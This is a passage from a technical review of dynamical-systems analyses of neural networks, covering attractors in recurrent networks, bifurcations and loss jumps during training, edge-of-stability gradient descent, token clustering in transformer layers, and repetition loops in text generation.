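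This agreement is partly a result of selection. The graph comparison requires every network to have the same number of fixed points, so the researchers discarded those with a different number. The discarded networks made up less than 10 per cent of the population, but they are the ones most likely to have learned a different solution. For context-dependent integration, the arrangement of fixed points still varied with the activation function.

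A single network can also reuse a solution across tasks. In *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024) studied networks that learn many tasks at once and found recurring structures, called dynamical motifs, that serve several tasks. *Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark* describes a set of 15 such tasks, with an extra input that tells the network which task to perform. In MemoryPro, the network receives an angle, waits while it is hidden and then outputs it. In MemoryAnti, it outputs the opposite direction. Both tasks require the network to hold an angle, which it can store as a position on a ring of fixed points. This ring is the shared motif, and the task input changes how the network uses it.

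### From separate points to a working model

When a recurrent network's state lies between several fixed points, it is unclear which one to linearise around. Smith and colleagues addressed this by training a recurrent network together with a second network that takes the current state and proposes a point for linearisation. The loss is lower when the proposed points are close to fixed points, and when the linear model stays close to the recurrent network and also solves the task. The resulting Jacobian switching model followed the network trained on the three-bit task through entire trials, whereas the standard linear approximation had to restart from the true state at every step.

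The extra training can change the network it is meant to explain. On the three-bit task, it produced eight points that were only marginally stable, an arrangement that differs from an ordinary GRU's. The same change occurred when Smith and colleagues started with a trained GRU. Their linear model accurately describes the altered network but not the original. They saw no dramatic change in the integration task or in a model of recordings from 202 neurons in a monkey making reaching movements. In the model of the monkey recordings, a single linear rule described every step of every trial.

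Ceni, Ashwin and Livi (2019), in *Interpreting recurrent neural networks behaviour via excitable network attractors*, represent a network as a graph in which each node is an attractor and each arrow is a possible switch from one attractor to another. A two-bit memory has four attractors and five possible inputs, so the network must handle 20 cases correctly. Each arrow has a threshold, the smallest push that triggers the switch. These thresholds help explain the network's errors and how much noise it can tolerate.

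Ceni and colleagues also found that their network briefly used extra dimensions when it switched. These dimensions account for little of the variation in its states, so a plot of only the main dimensions could fail to show how the network changes a memory.

### Memory without stable fixed points

If thousands of networks solve a task with attractors, it is tempting to conclude that the task requires them. Qian and Pehlevan (2025), in *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks*, tested this by training networks to avoid the usual solution. They first trained an ordinary reference network. They then trained another on the same task with the loss

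L′ = L + λS,

where L is the task error, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and S measures how well a linear map from the new network's activity can predict the reference network's activity. They left out the activity that directly drives the outputs, which both networks need. Predicting in the opposite direction would have left a loophole, because the new network could have run the old solution in some of its dimensions and filled the rest with irrelevant activity.

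The ordinary networks matched the earlier findings. Qian and Pehlevan trained 40 for each task, with different starting weights, and all 40 trained to integrate evidence did so along lines of fixed points. The penalised networks worked differently. On the three-bit task, the first penalised network had no stable fixed point at any of the eight outputs and relied on oscillations, although its outputs were slightly less clean. On MemoryPro, the ring of fixed points disappeared and the remembered angle was encoded in a direction that rotated over time.

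The penalised networks found different solutions from the ordinary ones. Qian and Pehlevan compared the networks using Dynamical Similarity Analysis, which assesses how activity changes over time rather than only its shape. The penalised networks differed from the ordinary ones far more than the ordinary ones differed from one another. They also behaved differently under unfamiliar conditions. Ordinary networks usually did better under the conditions they had trained on, but one penalised network clearly outperformed them on MemoryPro when noise was high and the angle had to be remembered for most of the trial.

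A fixed-point search can miss a memory. In the one-unit network with w = −1.5, which holds a bit in the timing of its oscillation, the search would find only an unstable point at 0. Looking for states that recur every two steps would reveal the memory, but larger networks can combine oscillations into patterns that never repeat exactly, which are harder to find.

A recurrent network can also have stable fixed points without learning them. *Riding the Fixed-Point Curve* (2026) studies the Continuous Thought Machine, a recurrent image classifier whose update rule depends on a memory that changes at every step. Its fixed point therefore keeps moving, and the state follows one step behind. The fixed points are strongly attracting, with a typical largest eigenvalue of 0.15. The typical value in an untrained version is 0.05, so the attraction comes from the architecture, and any explanation of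 what the classifier has learned has to start from where its fixed points move.

Qian and Pehlevan's result is also evidence about where the order in a trained network comes from. Networks can solve the integration task with or without a line attractor, so the task alone doesn't explain why all 40 ordinary networks developed one. The architecture and the training procedure must have favoured that solution. The data and the required outputs were the same for both kinds of solution, so this is more direct evidence that the architecture and training contribute to the order than a final complexity score could provide.

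## Do bifurcations explain sudden changes during training?

Most of the attractors in a trained recurrent network do not exist before training, so they must form as the weights change. An attractor appears through a bifurcation, which is abrupt even if the weights change smoothly. The loss can also change suddenly during training, either falling sharply after staying level for thousands of steps or jumping upwards for no obvious reason. Researchers have therefore asked whether bifurcations cause these changes.

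Studies of neural networks use the word "bifurcation" in two senses. In studies of a recurrent network's dynamics, the hidden state evolves and the weights are slowly changing parameters, so a bifurcation can add or remove an attractor of the hidden state. In studies of the training algorithm, the weights are the state, gradient descent is the rule that updates them, and the learning rate is the parameter. A bifurcation then occurs at the threshold where the updates overshoot and become unstable. An ordinary transformer has no long-run hidden state whose attractors could change, but unstable updates can occur in any network that learns by gradient descent.

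### Memories that appear and disappear

Essex, Janson and colleagues (2025), in *Memorisation and forgetting in a learning Hopfield neural network*, followed attractors as they formed. Their network resembles Hopfield's, but its neurons have continuous states and its weights change while it receives patterns. The weight ω between neurons i and j follows Hebb's rule, which strengthens connections between neurons that are active together:

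dωᵢⱼ/dt = (1/300) [F(xᵢ)F(xⱼ) − ωᵢⱼ].

Here xᵢ is the state of neuron i, and F is an S-shaped function. The network had 81 neurons and 3,240 distinct weights. The researchers showed it six random patterns in turn, each for 12 units of time, and repeated the cycle until time 6,000.

Neurons and weights change together during learning, so there is no obvious parameter that could cross a threshold. Essex and colleagues therefore used training time t as the single parameter of a standard bifurcation analysis. They froze the weights at a chosen t, removed the input, and found the fixed points of the frozen network and their eigenvalues.

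At the start, the only attractor was the state in which every neuron is at zero, so the network had no memories. At t = 6.5, a pitchfork bifurcation made this state unstable and created two attractors, much as in the one-unit network when w passes 1. Near t = 22.88, a pair of saddle-node bifurcations created two more attractors, each together with a saddle. Four more attractors appeared near t = 35.9.

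Many of these attractors did not last. At t = 200, a search from more than a thousand starting states found only two attractors. By t = 500 there were six, and the fifth pattern had its own. Near t = 509, two attractors each met a saddle and vanished, which is a saddle-node bifurcation in reverse. By t = 2,000, the fifth pattern no longer had its own attractor. At the end of training, five attractors represented the six patterns, with two patterns sharing one, and three other attractors represented no pattern. A second set of random patterns with the same statistics produced six separate memories.

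The researchers then switched the network to new patterns at t = 6,000. At about t = 6,065, an attractor that stored one of the old patterns met a saddle and disappeared. Less time had passed since the switch than one cycle through the original six patterns took. Machine-learning researchers call such a loss catastrophic forgetting and usually treat it as separate from forgetting within a single task, but in this network the same type of bifurcation destroyed attractors in both cases.

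Essex and colleagues also studied a network with three neurons and only three weights, so they could map the whole surface in weight space where a bifurcation occurs. The network gained two attractors when the weights crossed this surface at about t = 48, lost them when the weights returned at about t = 52, and gained them again when the weights crossed at about t = 79. In the larger network, the researchers tracked the fixed points directly but calculated only one cross-section of a bifurcation surface, so they could only infer that forgetting happens when the weights recross a surface they crossed earlier.

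Every nonzero attractor had a mirror image, because reversing the sign of every neuron's state leaves the frozen network's equations unchanged. The old memory that vanished at t = 6,065 had a mirror image that stored nothing and vanished at the same moment. These extra attractors come from the network's symmetry rather than from the patterns.

This is strong evidence that learning can create and destroy attractors through bifurcations. It does not explain jumps in a loss, because Hebb's rule does not use a loss function.

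### Upward jumps in the loss

Researchers have linked bifurcations to changes in loss since at least 1992, when Kenji Doya pointed out that even a one-unit recurrent network can pass through a bifurcation while it learns, and that its output may then jump past the desired value. *Bifurcations and loss jumps in RNN training* (Eisenmann, Monfared and colleagues, 2023) reviews this and later work, including one study that found no link between bifurcations and sudden changes in performance.

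Eisenmann and colleagues proved a link between certain bifurcations and infinite gradients in piecewise-linear recurrent networks, whose units pass on positive values unchanged and replace negative values with zero. In a simple one-unit example, each step replaces the state z with az + 1 while z is positive. For a below 1, the state settles at a fixed point, 1/(1 − a), which is 10 when a = 0.9 and 100 when a = 0.99. The gradient of this fixed point with respect to a is 1/(1 − a)², which is 100 in the first case and 10,000 in the second. Both the fixed point and its gradient go to infinity as a approaches 1, where the bifurcation occurs.

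Their first theorem establishes this result for fixed points and repeating cycles in networks of any size. A second theorem covers bifurcations in which a fixed point or cycle collides with a border between two linear regions. At these bifurcations the gradient shrinks to zero, so gradient descent has no direction to follow.

The researchers also wrote an algorithm that searches for the exact fixed points and cycles of these networks. They applied it to a 272-parameter network as it learned the recorded voltage of a rodent neuron. The loss jumped sharply upward several times. Just before one of these jumps, the network reproduced the neuron's spikes well. Then a fixed point or cycle went to infinity, as in the example, and the network's state diverged.

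A training method called generalised teacher forcing can prevent this. At each step it replaces the network's state with a mixture of that state and one estimated from the data, where α is the share taken from the estimate. Bifurcations of this type cannot occur if α is above 1 − 1/r, where r is the combined size of the two weight matrices. With r = 1.25, α has to exceed 0.2. In an example with ten units, the sharp jumps disappeared when α was 0.1. This is evidence that bifurcations caused the jumps, although teacher forcing also changes training in other ways.

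### One subtask improves while another gets worse

Bifurcations can also accompany sudden drops in loss. *Center-Manifold Reduction of Learning at Bifurcations* (Hazelden and Shea-Brown, 2026) analyses how gradient descent behaves near a bifurcation, starting from the fact that small changes in the weights have large effects there. In the one-unit tanh network, raising w from 1 to 1.01 moves the stable state by 0.17, while raising it from 1.5 to 1.51 moves it by only 0.004.

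The effects grow because the network recovers slowly from disturbances near a bifurcation. Suppose a change in a weight pushes the state by one unit at every step, and each step multiplies the existing displacement by m. After t steps the displacement is 1 + m + m² + … + mᵗ⁻¹. With m = 0.5 it never reaches 2, but with m = 1 it is 25 after 25 steps. In most bifurcations, the size of m approaches 1 along only one direction, so effects along it outgrow all the others.

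Hazelden and Shea-Brown express this as an approximation for how every state of the network, h, depends on all the weights, θ:

D_θ h ≈ (d_μ α ⊗ v) D_θ μ.

The number μ measures how far the weights are from the bifurcation, v is the critical direction, and α is the state's position along v at each step. A change in the weights therefore matters mainly through its effect on μ, and the states respond mainly along v. The approximation holds only if the trajectories stay near the changing fixed point and the growing effect is large compared with everything else.

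If a network is learning several subtasks, all their errors then have to act through the same direction. Let aₖ be the amount by which movement along this direction would raise the loss of subtask k, and let a be the sum over all subtasks. Gradient descent changes each loss at a rate of

dLₖ/ds ≈ −c aₖ a,

where s is training time and c is a positive number. With two subtasks and values of 3 and −1, a is 2. The first loss falls at a rate of 6c while the second rises at 2c. The total still falls, so a single loss curve would show only an improvement. The researchers call this effect "tunnel vision".

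They first tested the approximation on 32-unit networks, each built to contain one of the five standard bifurcations that can occur when a single parameter changes. As each network approached its bifurcation, the sensitivities concentrated in one direction for four of the types and in two directions for the fifth, in which an oscillation appears. The researchers derived the predicted pattern from the network's dynamics without fitting it to the measured sensitivities, and it became much more accurate close to the bifurcation. These tests show that the approximation works in networks of moderate size, but not how often bifurcations occur during ordinary training.

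One network was trained to either settle at one of two fixed points or follow a repeating orbit, depending on its starting state. Around training step 8,800, new fixed points appeared and the loss for the fixed-point subtask dropped abruptly, while the loss for the orbit rose. The network took much longer to learn the orbit but eventually learned both subtasks, so the delay was not due to a lack of capacity. The theory correctly predicted whether each loss would rise or fall in most cases, but it made large errors at a few events, where more than one direction probably mattered.

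In a final experiment, the researchers took a network trained on 15 tasks from the family that Driscoll and colleagues had studied, and gradually changed an input that signals whether to remember or respond. For MemoryPro, the remembered-angle task, sensitivity to the weights peaked in the range where the network's single fixed point was replaced by a ring of nearly neutral ones. Because the weights were fixed throughout, this result concerns bifurcations that an input causes in a trained network and does not show that the network passed through the same changes as it learned. Hazelden and Shea-Brown also warn that sensitivity can peak without a true bifurcation.

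### When gradient descent itself becomes unstable

A loss with a single weight is enough to derive the stability threshold of gradient descent. Let θ be the distance from the minimum and L = ½λθ², where λ is the curvature of the loss. The gradient is λθ, so a step with learning rate η gives

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − ηλθₜ = (1 − ηλ)θₜ.

Each step of gradient descent multiplies the error, the weight's distance from the minimum, by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ is the curvature of the loss. The error shrinks if this factor lies between −1 and 1, which requires ηλ to be between 0 and 2. With λ = 10 and η = 0.15, the factor is −0.5, so the weight overshoots the minimum but lands closer to it each time. With η = 0.21, the factor is −1.1, and after ten steps the error is 2.6 times its original size. With many weights, the same calculation applies along each principal direction of curvature, and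 the largest curvature reaches the threshold 2/η first.

On this simple loss, crossing the threshold makes the error grow forever. If the curvature varies from place to place, the weight can settle into an oscillation instead. Farid illustrates this with the loss (u² − 1)²/4, which has minima at −1 and 1, both with a curvature of 2. When ηλ passes 2, gradient descent stops converging to a minimum and alternates between two points. When ηλ reaches about 2.48, the cycle doubles to four points. It doubles again to eight near 2.58, and from about 2.62 the motion has no period of 64 steps or fewer. The change at 2 is a period-doubling bifurcation in the strict sense, because a fixed point loses stability and a stable cycle of two points replaces it.

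As Farid recounts, Cohen and co-authors found in 2021 that when every training step uses all the training data, the largest curvature of a neural network's loss tends to rise until it reaches 2/η. It then stays near that value while the loss keeps falling, though unevenly. This regime is called the edge of stability.

Damian and co-authors explained in 2022 why training can stay there, using a model with two variables:

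qₜ₊₁ = (1 − ηλₜ)qₜ

λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + η(α − bqₜ²).

In this model, q is the displacement along the direction of greatest curvature, α is the rate at which ordinary training increases that curvature, and b sets how strongly oscillations reduce it. While q is small, the curvature λ grows. Once ηλ exceeds 2, the oscillations grow too, until bq² exceeds α and the curvature falls. The network's own updates therefore keep the curvature near the threshold.

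Later work describes the average path rather than each oscillation. In 2024, Cohen and co-authors proposed an equation for this path, which they call the central flow. It keeps the largest curvature at 2/η and predicts the loss curves of real networks. Berthier derived it in 2026 by separating the fast oscillations from slower changes. In the same year, Litman showed that a weighted average of the curvature along the steps must equal 2/η.

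Farid's measurements show that several directions can be unstable at once. He trained a transformer with one block and two attention heads on sequences from a simple random process, using 56 learning rates from 0.02 to 4 and three random starts. Training succeeded in 144 of the 168 runs, and in a typical successful run the largest curvature finished about 7 per cent above the threshold of 2/η. In 26 runs he measured the six largest curvatures more precisely. At every step, between two and six of them exceeded the threshold, and the largest was 5 to 14 per cent above it. Yet the average curvature along the path the weights took matched 2/η to within 0.2 per cent.

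A curvature above 2/η therefore does not mean that training is about to diverge. The two-variable model has only one unstable direction, so it cannot describe this transformer fully. The experiment also used all the data at each step, whereas large language models train on small random batches. Every successful run finished at or just above the threshold, so being there cannot by itself explain why a loss drops when it does.

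Crossing the threshold can explain a temporary spike. Farid describes the smallest known example, in which two weights have to multiply to 1 and the loss is ½(w₁w₂ − 1)². The curvature across the valley of solutions is w₁² + w₂², which is smallest where the weights are equal. If the weights start near w₁ = 1.6 and w₂ = 0.4 with η = 0.95, the curvature is about 2.7, above the threshold of 2.11. The weights bounce across the valley and the loss jumps from 0.064 to 0.66, but the bouncing also carries them to a flatter part of the valley, where the curvature is 2.01 and they settle. It is still unknown whether this also causes the spikes seen when training large language models.

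Gradient descent can also become unstable when a recurrent network is near a bifurcation. In the one-unit example with resting state 1/(1 − a), suppose the loss is half the squared error of that state. The curvature at the minimum is then the square of the state's sensitivity to a. When a = 0.9, the curvature is 10,000, so the learning rate must be below 0.0002 for gradient descent to be stable. At a = 0.99, the limit is 0.00000002. A loss jump near a bifurcation may therefore come from unstable updates as well as from the change in the network's attractors.

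An experiment by Hazelden and Shea-Brown fits this explanation. In their task with fixed points and an orbit, the loss had several large spikes. Correcting the step size along the most sensitive direction did not remove the spikes, but correcting it along three directions did. One direction for the fixed points and two for the orbit would make three, although the researchers did not check that these were the directions involved.

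### A bifurcation theory of concepts and grokking

Yang (2026), in *Feature Lottery?*, applies the idea to networks without recurrent attractors. In the theory, a probe fits K identical bell curves to a network's internal vectors, with each curve centred on a point called a prototype. All the prototypes start at the average of the data. The probe is passive, so it learns from the network without affecting it.

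Let β be the precision of the bell curves, or 1 divided by their variance. If the data have variance σ² along some direction, the probe's loss has a curvature of

(β/K)(1 − βσ²)

for movements that separate the prototypes in that direction. This becomes negative when β exceeds 1/σ². The critical precision β_c is therefore 1 divided by the largest variance in any direction, and beyond it the prototypes separate through a pitchfork bifurcation. If the largest variance is 4, they separate once the standard deviation of each bell curve falls below 2. Yang treats this moment as the emergence of concepts and tracks the ratio β/β_c during training.

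The derivation is sound, but the bifurcation occurs in the probe, and the network itself can change smoothly throughout. The threshold β_c also depends only on how widely the vectors are spread, not on whether they form clusters. While the prototypes coincide, the best-fitting β is 1 divided by the average variance, and this exceeds β_c unless the variance is the same in every direction. A fully fitted probe would therefore be past the threshold for almost any data.

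Yang uses the theory to explain grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples quickly but starts to answer new ones correctly only much later. A small transformer, trained on 30 per cent of the possible sums, learned addition modulo 97, which wraps round to 0 after 96. The probe crossed its threshold at about step 37, and the transformer had memorised its examples by about step 250, but accuracy on new sums did not rise until about step 8,900. Yang interprets the delay as a slow escape from an unstable state.

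The delay depended strongly on weight decay, a setting that shrinks the weights slightly at every step.

| Weight decay | Average steps before accuracy on new sums rose |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 8,900 |
| 0.7 | 16,633 |
| 0.5 | 22,433 |
| 0.3 | 38,150 |
| 0.2 | 88,033 |
| 0.1 | 147,167 |
| 0 | No rise within 50,000 steps |

These runs show that weight decay strongly affects when grokking happens. They give little support to the idea that the bifurcation causes it, because the crossing came at about the same step in the three runs without weight decay, and none of those had grokked by the time they ended. Those three runs also finished with a higher β/β_c than the runs that grokked, whereas the pitchfork equation alone predicts faster escape further above the threshold. These three runs may have been too short to grok, since even with a weight decay of 0.1 the transformer needed almost three times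 as many steps.

The "feature lottery" in the title concerns sparse autoencoders. Yang trained one with 2,048 latents on the activations of Pythia-160M, a small language model, for 20,000 steps. Yang defined a latent's purity by taking the 100 tokens that activated it most strongly and calculating the share that belonged to the most common part of speech among them. The latents that ranked in the top tenth for purity at step 1,000 finished training with an average purity of 0.82, and those in the bottom tenth finished with 0.47. Randomly chosen tokens would score 0.22.

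The baseline for a prediction should be the average purity of all active latents, rather than 0.22, because that average is what choosing latents without looking at their early purity would give. It was 0.58 in the one run for which Yang reports it. Early ranking is therefore useful, but the gain is from 0.58 to 0.82. The correlation between early and final purity was 0.41 at step 1,000 and 0.88 at step 10,000, so much of the ranking was still undecided after the first 5 per cent of training.

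The correlation held for rare and common tokens and for dictionaries of 256 to 8,192 latents. It was close to zero before about step 200 and began to rise around step 261, which Yang identifies as the onset of the bifurcation. But latents that improve gradually would also tend to keep their early advantages, and Yang's theory predicts that the correlation is positive but not how large it is. Pythia's weights were also frozen, so the experiment shows how an autoencoder learns to describe a language model, not how the model acquired its concepts.

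The ratio may still be useful for monitoring. When Yang disrupted the training of an image network, the ratio departed from its normal course at epoch 2, about eight epochs before the network's clustering accuracy did. However, Yang tested each type of disruption in only one run and chose the cut-offs after seeing the results.

### When a sudden drop is a bifurcation

A loss curve alone cannot show whether a bifurcation caused a sudden change. The two-weight network that produced the spike can also produce a long plateau and a sudden drop without a bifurcation. If both weights start at 0.01 and the learning rate is 0.1, the loss begins at 0.50 and is still 0.47 after 30 steps. It then falls to 0.34 after 40 steps, 0.08 after 50 and 0.002 after 60. The weights start near a saddle at zero, where the gradient is tiny, and their distance from it grows by about 10 per cent per step. The saddle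 is unstable throughout, and the update rule does not change.

To show that a drop involves a bifurcation, researchers need to identify which state is moving and which parameter is changing, then find a fixed point or cycle that appears, disappears or changes stability when that parameter crosses a threshold. Essex and colleagues criticise an earlier study for treating a sudden change in the loss as enough evidence of a bifurcation. Farid calls a loss spike a bifurcation only when a parameter is shown to cross a stability threshold.

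Even a confirmed bifurcation at the right moment may not have caused the drop. In the Hopfield network, the zero state went through further pitchfork bifurcations that created only saddles and had no effect on the memories. Stronger evidence comes from predicting which losses will rise and fall, as Hazelden and Shea-Brown did, or from preventing the bifurcation and checking whether the sudden change disappears, as Eisenmann and colleagues did for upward jumps.

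Grokking does not yet meet this standard. Farid cites work in which measures of the network's internal mechanism improved steadily before its accuracy jumped, which suggests that the change looks sudden partly because of what researchers choose to measure. A simplified two-layer network does have a true phase transition, but that result covers only the simplified network. Likewise, calling the formation of induction heads in a language model a bifurcation is an analogy unless researchers find a state that loses stability when the heads form.

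## What is learned by treating a transformer's layers and its generated text as dynamical systems?

Bifurcations during training concern the weights. After training, a transformer's weights stay fixed, but its vectors still change from layer to layer, and its text still grows one token at a time.

Farid's November 2026 review sorts about 200 papers into a table of fifteen concepts, such as fixed points and limit cycles, with separate columns for depth, training and generation. It marks each filled entry as proved, measured or conjectured, where "proved" means proved for a mathematical model that may leave out much of a real transformer. Eleven of the 45 entries are empty, six of them under depth. Farid, who works at a company called Leo AI, ran his own experiments on a laptop processor, so they cover only small models.

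### Tokens as particles

A layer's update, from x to x + f(x), has the same form as one step in the approximate solution of a differential equation, with f as the velocity of x. Attention makes the update at each position depend on other positions, so the vectors move like particles that exert forces on one another. Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues (2023), in *A mathematical perspective on Transformers*, study a simplified version of this system:

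dxᵢ/dt = Pᵢ(Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ V xⱼ), where Aᵢⱼ = exp(β Qxᵢ · Kxⱼ) / Zᵢ.

The vector at position i is xᵢ. The attention weight Aᵢⱼ sets how strongly position j pulls on position i, and Zᵢ makes these weights add up to 1. The query matrix Q and the key matrix K determine which vectors count as similar, and β determines how sharply attention concentrates on the most similar ones. The value matrix V sets the direction of each pull. Pᵢ removes the part of the pull that would change the length of xᵢ, so every vector stays on a sphere of radius 1, which approximates the effect of layer normalisation.

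The model treats tokens as points on a sphere and has no MLPs, only one attention head, and the same matrices at every depth. If Q, K and V are identity matrices and there are at least three dimensions, all the tokens converge to a single point from almost every starting arrangement. When there are at least as many dimensions as tokens, Q and K can be any matrices, and tokens that start at random positions converge exponentially fast. The proof relies on the fact that so few random points almost certainly lie in one half of the sphere. Attention pulls the outermost token towards a weighted average of points that are no farther out, so the region that contains the tokens can only shrink.

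These theorems cover any finite number of tokens but not an infinite number. *Quantitative Clustering in Mean-Field Transformer Models* (2025) treats the infinite case, because existing approximations of one case by the other do not hold uniformly over unlimited time.

### Clusters that outlast the network

Convergence can be extremely slow. For two tokens separated by an angle φ, with Q, K and V leaving vectors unchanged, the equation reduces to

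dφ/dt = −2 sin φ / (1 + exp(β(1 − cos φ))).

With β = 1, tokens 90 degrees apart start to approach each other at 31 degrees per layer, counting each layer as one unit of time. With β = 9, they start at only 0.014 degrees per layer, so the angle would shrink by about a third of a degree over 24 layers. At the same β = 9, two tokens 10 degrees apart start to approach at 9 degrees per layer. Nearby tokens therefore merge quickly, while the resulting clusters hardly attract one another.

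Such long-lived but temporary arrangements are called metastable. In *Clustering in Causal Attention Masking*, Karagodin, Polyanskiy and Rigollet (2024) simulated 200 tokens on a circle with β = 64. By time 150 the tokens had formed seven clusters, which then barely moved until at least time 500. If one layer counts as one unit of time, these clusters took more layers to form than most transformers have, although a larger value matrix would speed up the dynamics.

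The theory of metastability is also incomplete. As Karagodin and colleagues explain, one theorem shows that tokens already close to a clustered arrangement stay there for an exponentially long time. Another shows that tokens spread evenly over the sphere form clusters, but these are too loose for the first theorem to apply.

### What decides where tokens settle

Language models use causal attention, in which each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. Karagodin and colleagues proved that if V leaves vectors unchanged, every token converges to the first token's starting position, whatever Q and K are. The first token never moves because it attends only to itself, and the others converge to it one after another.

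A network that reached this state would have lost all the information that distinguishes one continuation from another. The final layer of the small transformer trained on Mess3 contained a detailed fractal of beliefs, so it can't have collapsed. Any useful computation has to happen before the system reaches its long-run state.

The value matrix V can also stretch some directions more than others. In an earlier paper, *The emergence of clusters in self-attention dynamics* (2023), Geshkovski and the same co-authors proved that the type of arrangement tokens approach depends on the eigenvalues of V. Karagodin and colleagues conjectured that, under causal attention, Q and K would not affect where tokens settle. If the eigenvalues of V were positive and all different, every token would end at one of two opposite poles, along the direction V stretches most.

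Because later tokens don't affect earlier ones, mathematicians can study the tokens in order. *Two-Clustering Regime of Token Dynamics in Causal Attention* (2026) assumes that all the earlier tokens have settled at one of two poles, then works out how the next token moves.

Yi (2026), in *Attention Can Hold Tokens Apart*, disproved the conjecture with just two tokens in a plane. V multiplies the first coordinate by 8 and the second by 3. The first token rests at the pole (1, 0). Suppose the second is at (−0.8, 0.6) and gives a weight of ⅓ to the first token and ⅔ to itself. The total pull on it is

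⅓ (8, 0) + ⅔ (−6.4, 1.8) = (−1.6, 1.2).

This is twice the token's own vector, so nothing pushes it sideways and it stays where it is. Yi chose Q and K so that these weights occur at this position and the token returns after a small push. In 20,000 simulations from random starts, 38 per cent ended with the second token away from both poles. The example extends to more dimensions, longer sequences and discrete time steps. In another example, three tokens settle at least 90 degrees apart.

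When several directions share the largest eigenvalue, every equilibrium except a single cluster is unstable, and Yi proved that tokens converge to one cluster in some of these cases. Researchers therefore can't predict where tokens settle from a head's value matrix V alone, because the outcome also depends on the attention scores.

### What trained transformers do

Geshkovski and colleagues looked for clustering in ALBERT, a language model that reuses the same weights in every layer and so resembles the theory unusually closely. For one paragraph from Wikipedia, the token vectors became increasingly alike over 24 layers, and even more alike when the researchers ran the layers for 48 steps.

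Farid found a different pattern in GPT-2, where each layer has its own weights. He scaled the token vectors to length 1 and measured the length of their average, which is 1 if they all point the same way and close to 0 if they point in many unrelated directions. With random weights, this number rose from 0.19 to 0.80 over the twelve layers, as the theory predicts. In the trained model, it started at 0.81 and stayed between 0.76 and 0.87. Attention's tendency to pull tokens together is therefore visible in an untrained network, but something in the trained one offsets or hides it.

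The measure can't show whether the trained model's tokens form clusters, because vectors that share one large component but otherwise differ completely would also have an average length of about 0.8.

Farid also measured how much each layer magnifies small changes in its input. Because the number of layers is fixed, he used a finite-time Lyapunov exponent. For each layer, he found the largest factor by which it could stretch a small change, then took the logarithm and subtracted the growth of the vectors themselves. He applied this to checkpoints of two Pythia models, using eight prompts and contexts of 16 tokens.

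| Model | Mean exponent per layer, untrained | Mean exponent per layer, trained | Alignment, untrained | Alignment, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M (6 layers) | 0.75 | 2.32 | 0.67 | 0.36 |
| Pythia-160M (12 layers) | 0.59 | 2.17 | 0.52 | 0.22 |

In the smaller model, the typical layer's maximum stretching factor rose from about 2 to about 10. The network as a whole became only slightly more sensitive because the layers stopped stretching the same directions. If two layers each stretch one direction tenfold and leave the rest unchanged, together they can stretch a change a hundredfold when those directions coincide, but only tenfold when they are perpendicular. The alignment column gives the logarithm of the whole network's maximum stretching factor divided by the sum of the logarithms of the individual layers' maximum factors.

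These figures describe the most sensitive direction, not a typical one. *Chaos in reason* (Jaca, Török and Benedek, 2026) added small random changes to a token's vector in a model with 1.5 billion weights. The changes grew quickly in the first few layers, levelled off, and shrank in the last few. Attention and the MLPs amplified them, while normalisation counteracted the growth.

### Repetition loops

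In text generation, the state is the context, s, which contains all the text so far. The model gives each possible next token y a score z(y), called a logit, and the sampler chooses y with probability

P(y | s) = exp(z(y)/T) / Σ exp(z(y′)/T),

where the sum covers the whole vocabulary. The chosen token joins the context and the process repeats. The temperature T controls the randomness. As T approaches zero, the sampler always picks the highest-scoring token, which is called greedy decoding.

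Small models often fall into loops under greedy decoding. Farid ran GPT-2 and Pythia-160M on 40 prompts, and in each model 37 of them led to a phrase that repeated until the end of the 320-token run. Because the context keeps growing, such a loop can be an attractor only in a limited sense. The final layer's vectors still come close to repeating. In GPT-2, the typical distance between a vector and its counterpart one cycle earlier fell from 51 per cent of the vectors' length in the first cycle to 1.3 per cent in the twelfth, then stayed near 1 per cent.

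A loop ends when the sampler picks a different token. Suppose the repeated token's logit exceeds that of its only serious rival by Δ. The chance of leaving at that step is 1/(1 + exp(Δ/T)). With a gap of 2, this is 12 per cent at T = 1, 1.8 per cent at T = 0.5 and 0.03 per cent at T = 0.25. For a whole cycle at low temperature, the chance is approximately

r ≈ m exp(−Δ/T),

where Δ is now the smallest gap anywhere in the loop and m is the number of rivals with that gap. Physicists know this as the Arrhenius law. It gives the rate at which particles, jostled by heat, escape over an energy barrier, and here the logit gap acts as the barrier.

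Farid calculated escape probabilities at many temperatures from the stored logits, then used the law to estimate the barrier. The estimates typically differed from the true barrier by 6.9 per cent in GPT-2 and 5.7 per cent in Pythia-160M. This confirms that the approximation is good, but the comparison could not have refuted the law, because the law follows from the sampler's formula. The experiment's main question was how the barrier changes as the loop continues, which the formula does not determine.

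### A barrier that grows

In GPT-2, the median barrier rose from 0.36 in a loop's second cycle to 2.33 in the sixth and 3.63 in the twentieth. Each repetition makes the next one more likely. Whether a loop can last forever depends on how this growth continues. If the barrier rose by a fixed amount per cycle, the model would have a positive chance of never escaping, whatever the temperature. If it rose as γ ln c, where c is the number of cycles, this would be true only below T = γ. If it levelled off, the model would be certain to escape eventually, though it could take a very long time.

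Farid compared three curves for the barrier's growth, and one that levels off fit best for 21 of GPT-2's 36 loops and 26 of Pythia-160M's 37. A different curve fit the other loops better, but logits are bounded in practice, so the barrier can't grow without limit.

Levelling off means that no single temperature separates permanent loops from temporary ones. For GPT-2, the temperature at which a typical loop has an even chance of surviving falls from 0.67 for one cycle to 0.40 for 1,024 cycles. The law predicts that this temperature should be

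T½ ≈ Δ∞ / (ln m + ln(N/ln 2)),

where N is the number of cycles and Δ∞ is the final barrier. For N of at least 4, the formula matches the GPT-2 results to within 0.009, but only with fitted values of 7.0 for Δ∞ and 10.6 for ln m. The median final barrier fitted to the loops themselves was only 4.2, and a value of 10.6 for ln m corresponds to about 40,000 rival tokens. Escape at realistic temperatures therefore depends on a huge number of individually unlikely tokens, which a single barrier doesn't describe well.

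Larger models form deeper traps, at least within the Pythia family.

| Model | Median final barrier | Temperature for an even chance of lasting 16 cycles |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 3.0 | 0.43 |
| Pythia-160M | 3.6 | 0.48 |
| Pythia-410M | 4.5 | 0.59 |
| Pythia-1B | 4.8 | 0.64 |

### Controlling the temperature

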